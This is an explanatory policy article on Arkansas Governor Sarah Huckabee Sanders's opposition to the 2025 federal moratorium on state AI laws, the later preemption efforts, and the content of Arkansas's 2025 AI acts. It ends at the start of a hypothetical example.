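# Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders on AI: Arkansas's AI policy and the Republican governors' letter against a ten-year ban on state AI laws

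## Background: the governor and the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

Sarah Huckabee Sanders is the Republican governor of Arkansas and was a White House press secretary under President Donald Trump. She took office in 2023 as the state's first woman governor. Her father, Mike Huckabee, governed Arkansas for more than two terms and is now Trump's ambassador to Israel, according to the Associated Press report *Republican Sarah Huckabee Sanders wins reelection for governor in Arkansas* (2026). On 3 November 2026 she won a second term, defeating the Democratic state senator Fred Love and the Libertarian Colt Shelby, as Grajeda (2026) reported in *Sarah Huckabee Sanders wins second term as Arkansas governor*.

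Sanders's place in national AI policy comes mostly from a dispute with her own party in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill containing much of Trump's domestic program. It included a provision barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (the moratorium). Sanders supported the rest of the bill. She told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it would be "a huge win for the American people" but should not take away states' right to regulate AI, as Adams reported in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill* (2025). On 27 June she led 16 other Republican governors in writing to the leaders of both chambers to ask them to remove the moratorium. Trump, whose spokeswoman she had been, wanted the bill passed by 4 July.

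The proposed ban put recent Arkansas laws at risk. The state's legislature, the General Assembly, holds its regular session in odd-numbered years and meets in even-numbered years mainly to pass a budget. Most of the state's AI laws therefore date from 2025, including acts on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on the use of a person's likeness. Sanders had signed these laws only months before Congress debated the ban. The next regular session opens in January 2027, and a ten-year ban starting in July 2025 would have spanned five regular sessions.

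### Preemption, and why the provision was in a budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules in the fields it has power to regulate. It usually does this by writing its own rule. Suppose a state requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. If Congress passes a national disclosure rule that preempts the state's, companies follow the national one. Under a moratorium on state AI laws, companies have no disclosure rule to follow unless Congress later writes one.

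The 2025 proposal was a moratorium of this kind, and several members of Congress attacked it because there was no federal rule to take the place of state laws. In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), California House Democrats objected to a ban "without any meaningful federal alternative." The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said at a hearing in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive." Supporters regarded the gap as temporary, and Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce called for a "time out" to settle the question at the federal level. Federal law did address some uses of AI. Also in May, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without consent, including AI-generated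 ones.

Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, but the procedure they used for the budget bill, reconciliation, needs only a simple majority. A ban on state AI laws might therefore pass without Democratic votes as part of a reconciliation bill.

Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, the rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to their policy purpose. Any senator may object to a provision. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. Much of the redrafting in June 2025 aimed to get the moratorium past this rule, and the moratorium's exceptions changed in the process.

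### The House version

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the provision on 13 May 2025. It barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI. Before the floor vote, Republicans limited the ban to AI systems in interstate commerce and added an exception for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that these changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

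The operative clause barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (reprinted in full in the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025). States could still pass such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few would bother to pass laws they could not enforce (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*).

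Two separate exceptions followed. The longer one protected a state law that met all of these conditions:

- Its "primary purpose and effect" was to "remove legal impediments to, or facilitate the deployment or operation of," AI, or else to "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" in a way that helped people adopt it.
- It placed no "substantive" requirement on AI, whether the requirement concerned "design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability," taxes, fees or anything else. A requirement could stand if federal law imposed it, or if it arose "under a generally applicable law" and applied "in the same manner" to other systems with comparable functions.
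- Any fee or bond was "reasonable and cost-based" and treated AI like other systems that do a comparable job.

The other exception covered "any provision of a law or regulation to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty." The ban had no exception specifically for child sexual abuse material or likeness rights.

The word "and" joined the exception's three conditions, so a law had to meet all of them. Read literally, the exception would not have covered a general fraud statute, because the main purpose of such a statute is not to promote AI. A better argument for sparing the statute was that a law that never singles out AI arguably does not "regulate" AI, so the ban would not apply to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, took that view and held that states could still apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically.

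The exception for criminal penalties was much clearer. Cantwell accepted that states could still prosecute people who spread sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings that falsely show an identifiable person). However, a state law that let the victim sue for damages would have been unenforceable. She was less sure about laws protecting a performer's voice or image, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, and wrote only that the provision could preempt them because they specifically mention AI.

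The ban's reach also depended on its broad definitions. It defined an "automated decision system" as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making." That includes a lot of software that few people would call AI. Cantwell also concluded that states would have lost the power to enforce rules on their own agencies' purchase and use of commercial AI products, but not on systems the states built themselves. More than a year later, with data centers an issue in the 2026 campaigns, Center for American Progress Action argued in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* (2026) that the ban would also have covered local limits on AI data centers, because the definition of an AI system included "hardware." The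 provision never uses the phrase "data center," so courts would have had to decide whether the ban covered those limits.

### The Senate versions and the broadband money

The House version of the ban was hard to justify as a budget measure, because it did not depend on the $500 million that the same text provided for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems. On 5 June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the ban to federal grants. It changed the law behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service, so that a state enforcing AI laws could receive no money from the program. It also added $500 million to the program and let states spend grants on AI infrastructure.

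The ban kept the House wording almost unchanged, but the exceptions changed, as the full text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows. Cruz kept the protection for laws that facilitate AI and the conditions on fees. He replaced the House's equal-treatment test with a shorter formula that allowed a requirement if it came from federal law or from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." He also removed the exception for criminal penalties. Under the House text, a prosecutor in a state like Arkansas could have cited an express exception when charging someone over AI-generated abuse images. Under the 5 June text, the prosecutor would have had to argue that the statute was generally applicable, which is hard to argue about a provision written for AI.

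Cruz revised the text again later in June to satisfy the parliamentarian. The ban became a "temporary pause," still lasting ten years, Axios (2025) reported. On 27 June, the day the governors sent their letter, the parliamentarian allowed a narrower version to stay in the bill, according to News From The States. In theory, a state could stop enforcing its AI laws in exchange for a share of the new $500 million, or turn down the money and keep enforcing them.

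Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about whether states really had that choice. Cruz said the conditions attached only to the new money. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, replied that every state would have to certify compliance before passing any of its existing grant on to broadband companies, even if it wanted nothing from the new fund. Utah, for example, had $317 million waiting. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, read the text more narrowly than Cantwell but also disagreed with Cruz. On their reading, a state that took any of the $500 million and then broke the terms, even by accident, could lose its entire earlier grant. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the Commerce Department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the ban would apply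 when the department paid the money out again. The new fund was about 1.2 percent the size of the old one, so on either of these readings the pressure on states came mainly from money Congress had already promised them.

Bullock and Arnold also thought private companies could probably enforce the ban. The clause was a flat prohibition, and courts have read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private parties sue to block a preempted state law. An AI company facing a state lawsuit could then have raised the moratorium as a defense. In a separate memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), they argued that private enforcement created another Byrd rule problem, because the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending and a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe that way.

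### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote

Blackburn had been planning an amendment to strike the provision. On Sunday 29 June, two days after the governors' letter, she and Cruz announced a deal instead. Under the deal, the pause would last five years, and the text would name the kinds of state law she wanted to protect. Blackburn said in a statement quoted by Axios (2025) that the change would exempt laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals."

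The new exception covered "a generally applicable law or regulation." Its examples included laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, laws on children's safety online and on child sexual abuse material, and laws that protect publicity rights or a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness." It also covered "a body of common law." To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, in order "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose of the law or regulation." The wording comes from Cantwell's statement against the deal, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

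Lawyers immediately disagreed about that condition. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in another commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, argued that it applied to every item on the list, because a comma separates it from "common law," and because common law is so general that it hardly needs such a limit. If so, the ELVIS Act would probably have failed the test, since almost all of its burden falls on AI companies, and the deal would not have protected the law it was meant to save. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favored the moratorium, disagreed in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that generally applicable laws had been exempt all along, that the compromise only named a few of them, and that states were more likely to stretch the exception than to be harmed by it. Even under that reading, a law written solely for AI would have to qualify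 as generally applicable before it got any benefit from being on the list.

It was even less clear whether the ban covered criminal laws. Cantwell's statement listed criminal bans on non-consensual intimate images among the laws at risk, which suggests that the House exception for criminal laws had not been restored. But it also described election deepfake laws as unenforceable only if they carried no criminal penalties, which suggests that the exception was back in the bill.

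The deal lasted about a day. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told CIO Dive that the new language "fixes nothing." On 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the agreement and filed an amendment to strike the whole AI section, which Cantwell supported. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans resisted because they thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping, and some because they disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

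At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, during a marathon session of amendments, the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Opposition to preemption was narrower than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had written the Senate provision and spoken on the floor twenty minutes earlier, voted to remove it, as did every other Republican who had been ready to accept the five-year deal two days before. The vote does show that, once Blackburn withdrew her support, almost nobody in the Senate thought this version worth defending.

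In a statement from the Arkansas Governor's Office, *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, Sanders called the result "a monumental win for state leaders" and thanked Blackburn. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie. The House agreed to the Senate's text on 3 July, and Trump signed the bill on 4 July without any limit on state AI laws. He issued an executive order on the subject that December.

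## The case for state AI laws and the case for one federal rule

Sanders argued against the moratorium twice in two days, in a Washington Post op-ed on 26 June 2025 and in the governors' letter of 27 June. Much of the wording is the same, including the praise for the rest of the budget bill.

Sanders mainly argued that the moratorium would suspend laws states had already passed against particular abuses of AI while the country waited for what she called "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. As examples, the 17 Republican governors (2025) cited Arkansas's laws on sexually explicit AI images and on the use of a person's likeness, and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. The governors wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy," where one state tries a rule at its own risk and others copy it if it works. The idea comes from a 1932 dissent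 by Justice Louis Brandeis.

Sanders was blunter about Congress in her op-ed, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, than in the letter. She pointed to Congress's "glacial movement to protect kids from the harms of social media" and predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze it on AI as well. Neither point is in the letter, which had to be acceptable to 16 other governors. She also wrote in the op-ed that Arkansas would be "unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade." That depended on the version of the ban, because the House text exempted laws with criminal penalties and Cruz's June text did not.

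In the letter, the governors also made a complaint about procedure that isn't in the op-ed, objecting that Congress was "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate." They had some grounds for this, since the House passed the ban nine days after a committee first took it up, and senators were still rewriting it in the week of their vote.

### Who signed the letter

The governors who signed with Sanders were Kay Ivey of Alabama, Mike Dunleavy of Alaska, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Brad Little of Idaho, Kim Reynolds of Iowa, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Mike Kehoe of Missouri, Greg Gianforte of Montana, Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, Henry McMaster of South Carolina, Larry Rhoden of South Dakota, Bill Lee of Tennessee, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mark Gordon of Wyoming.

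Ten Republican governors did not sign the letter: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Mike Braun of Indiana, Tate Reeves of Mississippi, Joe Lombardo of Nevada, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, Mike DeWine of Ohio, Greg Abbott of Texas, Phil Scott of Vermont, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia and Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia. Not signing is weak evidence that a governor supported the moratorium. DeSantis attacked the next attempt at preemption within months, and Braun later helped lead a group of governors who asked Congress to leave room for state laws.

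### The arguments for one rule, and the replies

The best-known advocates of a single federal rule are Trump, Cruz and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump has made the case most often in public, and his December 2025 executive order contains the fullest official version of it.

Trump's case for one federal rule starts with the cost of conflicting state rules. Companies "can't go to 50 different sources" for approval, he said when he signed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The order describes a patchwork of state rules that makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups" (Federal Register, 2025). A large company can pay lawyers to track every legislature and can build different versions of a product for different states. A firm of ten people may have to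 follow the strictest rule everywhere or stay out of some states. The patchwork is real, with 40 states enacting AI laws in 2025 alone, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by LexisNexis (2025). But the number of laws doesn't measure their cost, since a ban on sexual deepfakes costs a software firm far less than a duty to test its products for bias. Trump's order doesn't estimate the total cost and names only one state's law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.

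The governors did not answer the point about cost directly. They came closest when they called their laws "commonsense changes that every state, and Congress, should get behind." If every state adopted the same basic protections, the patchwork would shrink. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican opponent of preemption, was more candid in an interview quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He was sure that some states had a "crazy regulation" or two, but thought it was worth accepting those to keep state laws that protect children.

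Trump's second argument is that state AI laws can interfere with interstate commerce. AI companies sell the same model across the country, so a rule written in California can change the product that people in Arkansas use. According to the order, some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." But if a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, a court can strike it down without a moratorium. The argument therefore supports lawsuits against particular laws better than it supports a ban on nearly all of them. The governors also appealed to the Constitution, calling the moratorium "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned." Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, however, so their objection is about whether it should use that power.

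Both sides bring up China. "There's only going to be one winner here," Trump said at the signing, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the contest was "pass/fail." The governors agreed that AI dominance mattered but wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" for it. They cited state bans on Chinese-owned farmland as proof that they take China seriously, but those bans have no bearing on whether state AI laws slow American companies down. Nobody in the dispute, including Trump's side, has shown how much a law like Arkansas's would delay a new model.

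Supporters of the moratorium also answered the charge that Congress was slow. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group that has sued states over their technology laws, said a pause "gives Congress the room to develop clear, consistent and nationwide policies," according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Sanders expected the opposite, and her prediction has held up well so far. Seventeen months after the letter, Congress has still not passed a general AI law. This doesn't fully test her prediction, because nobody knows what Congress would have done with a moratorium in force. But a company that already has relief from state laws has less reason to bargain for a federal one, so Bos's expectation is harder to defend.

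Most people on both sides would accept a national standard. Sanders invited Congress to adopt the same protections as Arkansas, and Trump's order calls for a national framework that protects children and respects copyright. But until Congress acts, Trump wants the federal government to restrain state laws, while Sanders wanted states to keep enforcing them. Some of her allies went further and opposed preemption altogether. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, and five other groups representing states, counties and cities signed a letter asking Congress to reject "any future attempts to preempt" state and local AI policy.

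### How much the letter mattered

By the time Sanders wrote to Congress, opposition to the moratorium was already broad. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against it in May, and 260 state legislators from both parties signed another in early June. On the day of the op-ed, eight Republican state lawmakers held a press conference against the ban, and the NASCIO letter is dated the same day. In the op-ed, Sanders acknowledged that Blackburn and Hawley were already leading the fight in the Senate and asked other senators to join them. In *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*, the consumer group Public Citizen listed her among the opponents, along with the legislators, the attorneys general and evangelical organizations.

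Arkansas's Republican attorney general, Tim Griffin, signed the May letter too. He told Arkansas PBS that states should be careful not to overregulate AI and stifle innovation, the Little Rock radio station KUAR (2025) reported.

The governors added pressure from inside the party. Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 came from states whose governors had signed the letter, as did its two addressees, Thune of South Dakota and Johnson of Louisiana. A Republican senator who voted to strip the provision could now point to a governor who supported both Trump and the rest of the bill. Some Republican senators reportedly wanted to protect their own states' laws, which fits this account, although they could have reached that view without the letter.

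The sequence of events suggests that Blackburn was decisive. Her own governor had signed the letter, but it did not persuade her to hold out for full removal, and she made the deal with Cruz. The deal then drew new opposition, including from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025), which complained that the two senators had written it without the group's input. The 99–1 vote came only after Blackburn abandoned the deal.

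Sanders's office emphasized her role. Its statement on the vote credited her calls to remove the ban in the title and recounted the op-ed and the letter in the text. Independent reporting supports part of this account. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* confirmed on 27 June who had signed the letter and that Sanders had led it. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, an article on Blackburn's Senate website, cited Arkansas's laws under Sanders as an example of states filling a gap that Congress had left. Both articles show that Sanders was a prominent opponent with useful examples, but neither shows that she changed a vote.

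### The defense bill and Sanders's two statements

The idea returned within five months. In November 2025 Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led a push to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 18 November Trump endorsed the idea on social media, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes."

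Sanders publicly objected again, this time to something Trump had personally requested. "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities," she wrote, as quoted in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025). DeSantis called the maneuver "an insult to voters." More than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose it.

On 2 December, the Daily Signal asked Sanders's office about the possible return of the ban. The office replied that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration to win the race against China "and also protect Americans" (Adams, 2025, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*). The reply neither endorsed preemption nor mentioned states' right to regulate AI, which she had defended to the same news site in June.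 She may have changed her position, or she may only have wanted to avoid a second fight with Trump over a provision that was already failing. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had said by then that the idea had "lost its momentum."

Congress left preemption out of the defense bill because Republicans were split, according to *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025). Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" and said leaders were looking for another place.

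### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order of 11 December 2025 relies on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. A state with a law on the list loses access to part of its BEAD money, the funds not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
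- Other agencies must consider whether to make discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser must draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws.

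The order makes exceptions for child safety laws, most data center laws and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These cover much of what Sanders had defended in June. But they appear in the section on the draft law and limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. They do not bind the task force, the commerce secretary or the grant-making agencies. The administration could in principle still challenge a child safety law in court or put it on the list, though it would have to explain why it was attacking a kind of law it had promised to leave alone in legislation.

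At least one signatory, Governor Pillen of Nebraska, found the exceptions reassuring and supported the order. He said it "does not appear to be as sweeping or disruptive as some had feared," according to the Platte Institute's *How Changes in AI Regulation Could Affect Nebraska*. He also said the order explicitly preserved states' power to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material, though the text does not go that far. Bloomberg Government still counted Sanders among the Republican governors at odds with Trump when he signed the order, but quoted no new statement from her.

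### Pressure on Republican states

The order affected state legislatures before any court ruled on a state law. In Utah, whose governor had signed the 2025 letter, an AI safety bill failed after the White House sent lawmakers a memo opposing it mid-session. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that backed the bill, said the memo created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it," according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI bill that DeSantis supported, but the House speaker refused to bring it to the floor and said he shared the White House's view. That week, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon such bills.

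*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reported that most AI bills also stalled in 2026 in Oklahoma, whose governor had signed the letter too. The order is a less certain cause there than in Utah, because bills fail for many reasons. States across the country kept legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that lawmakers dropped broad bills on bias in AI systems and returned with narrower ones on chatbots and children, AI at work and catastrophic risk. Arkansas's 2026 session doesn't show whether the order had an effect there, because the legislature met mainly to pass a budget.

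### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would preempt laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which also covered laws on how people use AI. A state could presumably still punish someone who makes a deepfake, but it might not be able to regulate how a company trains the model that produced it.

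More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the draft anyway. They objected that it would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections," according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. They thought the word "development" would cover laws on models trained on child abuse material or copyrighted work, and that companies would argue for the broadest meaning in court. Sanders and Blackburn had made the same complaint about a missing federal rule a year earlier.

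A Senate draft reported in September came closer to meeting it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would override state AI laws, but it would also put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would do little for someone whose classmate has made a fake nude image of them, so whether a state like Arkansas should want to trade its laws for federal ones depends on whether the duty of care covers the harms its own laws address.

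On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association published principles for dividing responsibility for AI between the federal government and the states. A council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Braun and Cox, drew them up. They are meant to inform the incoming Congress and make state rules more consistent, according to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The federal government would handle national and international risks, while states would keep the power to protect their residents and govern the use of AI within their own responsibilities. According to Stanciuc's *'Humans must stay in control'* (2026), the council also wants help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, safeguards based on evidence, and independent safety reviews of advanced models.

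These governors concede more to the other side than the 2025 signatories did. They accept that federal and state rules should not conflict or duplicate each other, and that regulation should not favor large companies over small ones. Trump had made both complaints about the patchwork of state laws. In return, the governors want Congress to work with states on national standards and to be careful about overriding state laws. Their principles don't settle the hardest cases, such as a law on how chatbots interact with children, which protects a state's residents but also determines how a national product works.

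Sanders is not one of the council's four leaders. She has made no known statement on preemption in 2026, and her office's latest known comment on it is its reply of 2 December 2025.

Congress has not settled the question either. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found Congress more willing to regulate in September but saw no quick path to a law. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) thought a federal standard possible in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but did not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws. The new Congress and Arkansas's next regular legislative session both begin in January 2027.

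## What Arkansas's 2025 AI laws do, and whether the moratorium would have stopped them

Four Arkansas laws matter most to Sanders's argument. Act 977 covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and Act 827 covers sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. Act 159 covers the commercial use of a person's image or voice, and Act 927 covers who owns what generative AI produces. Republican legislators sponsored all four, and Sanders signed them between 25 February and 22 April 2025.

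None of these laws had taken effect when Congress debated the moratorium. An Arkansas act with no emergency clause or stated effective date takes effect the day after the deadline for referendum petitions. *Opinion No. 2025-032*, by the state's attorney general (Griffin, 2025), gives that day as 5 August 2025. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists 21 April for Act 927 and 21 July for Act 977, but neither act has an emergency clause or a stated date, so the attorney general's date is the better one. If Trump had signed the budget bill on 4 July with the moratorium still in it, the ban would have started a month before the laws took effect.

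### Act 977: AI-generated child sexual abuse material

On 22 April, Sanders signed the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 977 of the Regular Session* (2025), whose lead sponsors were Representative Stephen Meeks and Senator Joshua Bryant. Arkansas already banned a computer-generated image that "depicts a child or incorporates the image of a child" in sexually explicit conduct. That wording left room to argue that the ban covered only images of real children. Act 977 extends the ban to images "indistinguishable" from those of a real child, meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that they show an actual child. The ban still does not cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings.

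The act makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, possess or view such images, among other things. It creates no new penalties, so the existing ones for child sexual abuse material apply. It also amends the offense of using a computer to facilitate child sexual abuse, a Class B felony that carries five to twenty years in prison.

AI companies need to check whether their own models will produce this material, and a plain ban would make some of those checks a crime. Act 977 therefore exempts online services that generate such images during good-faith "adversarial testing," in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The testing must be done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The exemption applies only to an "interactive computer service," a federal legal term for online platforms and similar services, so it does not clearly cover a university researcher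 working alone.

The ban on wholly synthetic images carries some constitutional risk. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, partly because making them involved no real child. Congress replaced it in 2003 with a narrower ban that, like Arkansas's, uses the word "indistinguishable." A defendant in Arkansas could still raise a First Amendment defense if the image showed no real child and was not legally obscene.

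### Act 827: sexual deepfakes

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 827 of the Regular Session* (2025), sponsored by Meeks and Senator Clint Penzo, became law on 17 April. The act makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute, without consent, a deepfake that shows an identifiable person nude or engaged in sexual conduct. The image must look authentic to an ordinary person. A first offense is a Class A misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail, and later offenses are Class D felonies, with up to six years in prison. Internet, telephone and cable providers are exempt for content that other people supply. A separate 2025 law covers the distribution of intimate images without consent, according to MultiState's *Arkansas AI Policy Overview*.

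The act also allows civil suits by the attorney general and by victims. The attorney general can sue the provider or developer of an image tool if a user made the deepfake wholly or substantially by prompting the tool and the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place." The victim can also sue the company, or whoever was responsible for making the image, and can seek a court order and damages, including punitive damages. A victim who wins also recovers attorney's fees.

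The safeguards requirement appears only in the attorney general's part of the act. If a user gets around a company's block on requests for nude images of real people, the attorney general would have to prove that the company's safeguards were unreasonable. As the act is written, the victim would not have to prove this and could sue even a careful company whose tool produced the image. A court might still require the victim to prove some fault, since strict liability for a stranger's crime would be unusual. The act also does not define "reasonable safeguards", so companies cannot tell from it how much filtering is enough.

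### Act 159: commercial use of a likeness or voice

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 159 of the Regular Session* (2025) amends the Frank Broyles Publicity Rights Protection Act of 2016, which gives people a property right in the commercial use of their identity. Representative R. Scott Richardson and Bryant sponsored Act 159, which was signed on 25 February. It adds AI-generated images to the definitions of "photograph" and "likeness," and defines a "voice" as any sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. An advertiser now needs permission to use a clone of a singer's voice, just as it would to use the singer's photograph. Act 159 sets no new penalty, so people whose rights are violated rely on the 2016 law's civil remedies.

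Because the 2016 law concerns commercial use, Act 159 does not cover most deepfakes that people make to humiliate or mislead. For example, it does not apply to a student who posts a fake recording of a teacher without trying to sell anything.

One clause helps online platforms. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects them from liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state publicity right counts as intellectual property under that exception. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit decided that it does and let a newscaster sue Facebook over advertisements that used her picture. The Ninth Circuit had decided in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property rights.

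Act 159 favors platforms by providing that Arkansas's publicity rights "are not considered intellectual property for purposes of" Section 230. A singer whose cloned voice is used in a user's advertisement can still sue the advertiser, but would have more trouble suing the site. The clause may not settle the question, because federal courts interpret Section 230 and don't have to accept a state's classification of its own law. It also gives less protection to a company whose own AI tool made the clone, since Section 230 protects companies only for content that someone else provided.

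### Act 927: who owns what AI makes

Richardson and Bryant also sponsored the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 927 of the Regular Session* (2025), signed on 21 April. It has two main rules:

- The person who gives a generative AI tool its "input or directive" owns the content it generates, provided that the content does not infringe anyone's copyright or other intellectual property.
- The person who supplies the data to train a model owns the trained model, provided that they acquired the data lawfully and have not signed away ownership by contract.

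If an employer directs an employee to use the tool as part of the job and controls the work, the employer owns the "model training data and generated content." This part of the law is loosely drafted. The employer's rule doesn't cover the trained model, which is usually the valuable part. The rule on trained models could also produce strange results. A shop that fine-tunes a large company's model on a few hundred product descriptions has supplied data "to train" a model, so without a contract it might claim to own the resulting model. AI companies' terms of service will usually prevent that.

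The act has no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. *States Eye AI Ownership Laws To Fill Federal IP Gaps* (Moreno, 2026) called it the first rule of its kind and reported that lawmakers in other states were considering their own.

#### An example: the designer's poster

Suppose a freelance designer in Little Rock prompts an image generator for a poster of a heron and puts the unedited result on her website. A T-shirt company copies the image and sells it on shirts.

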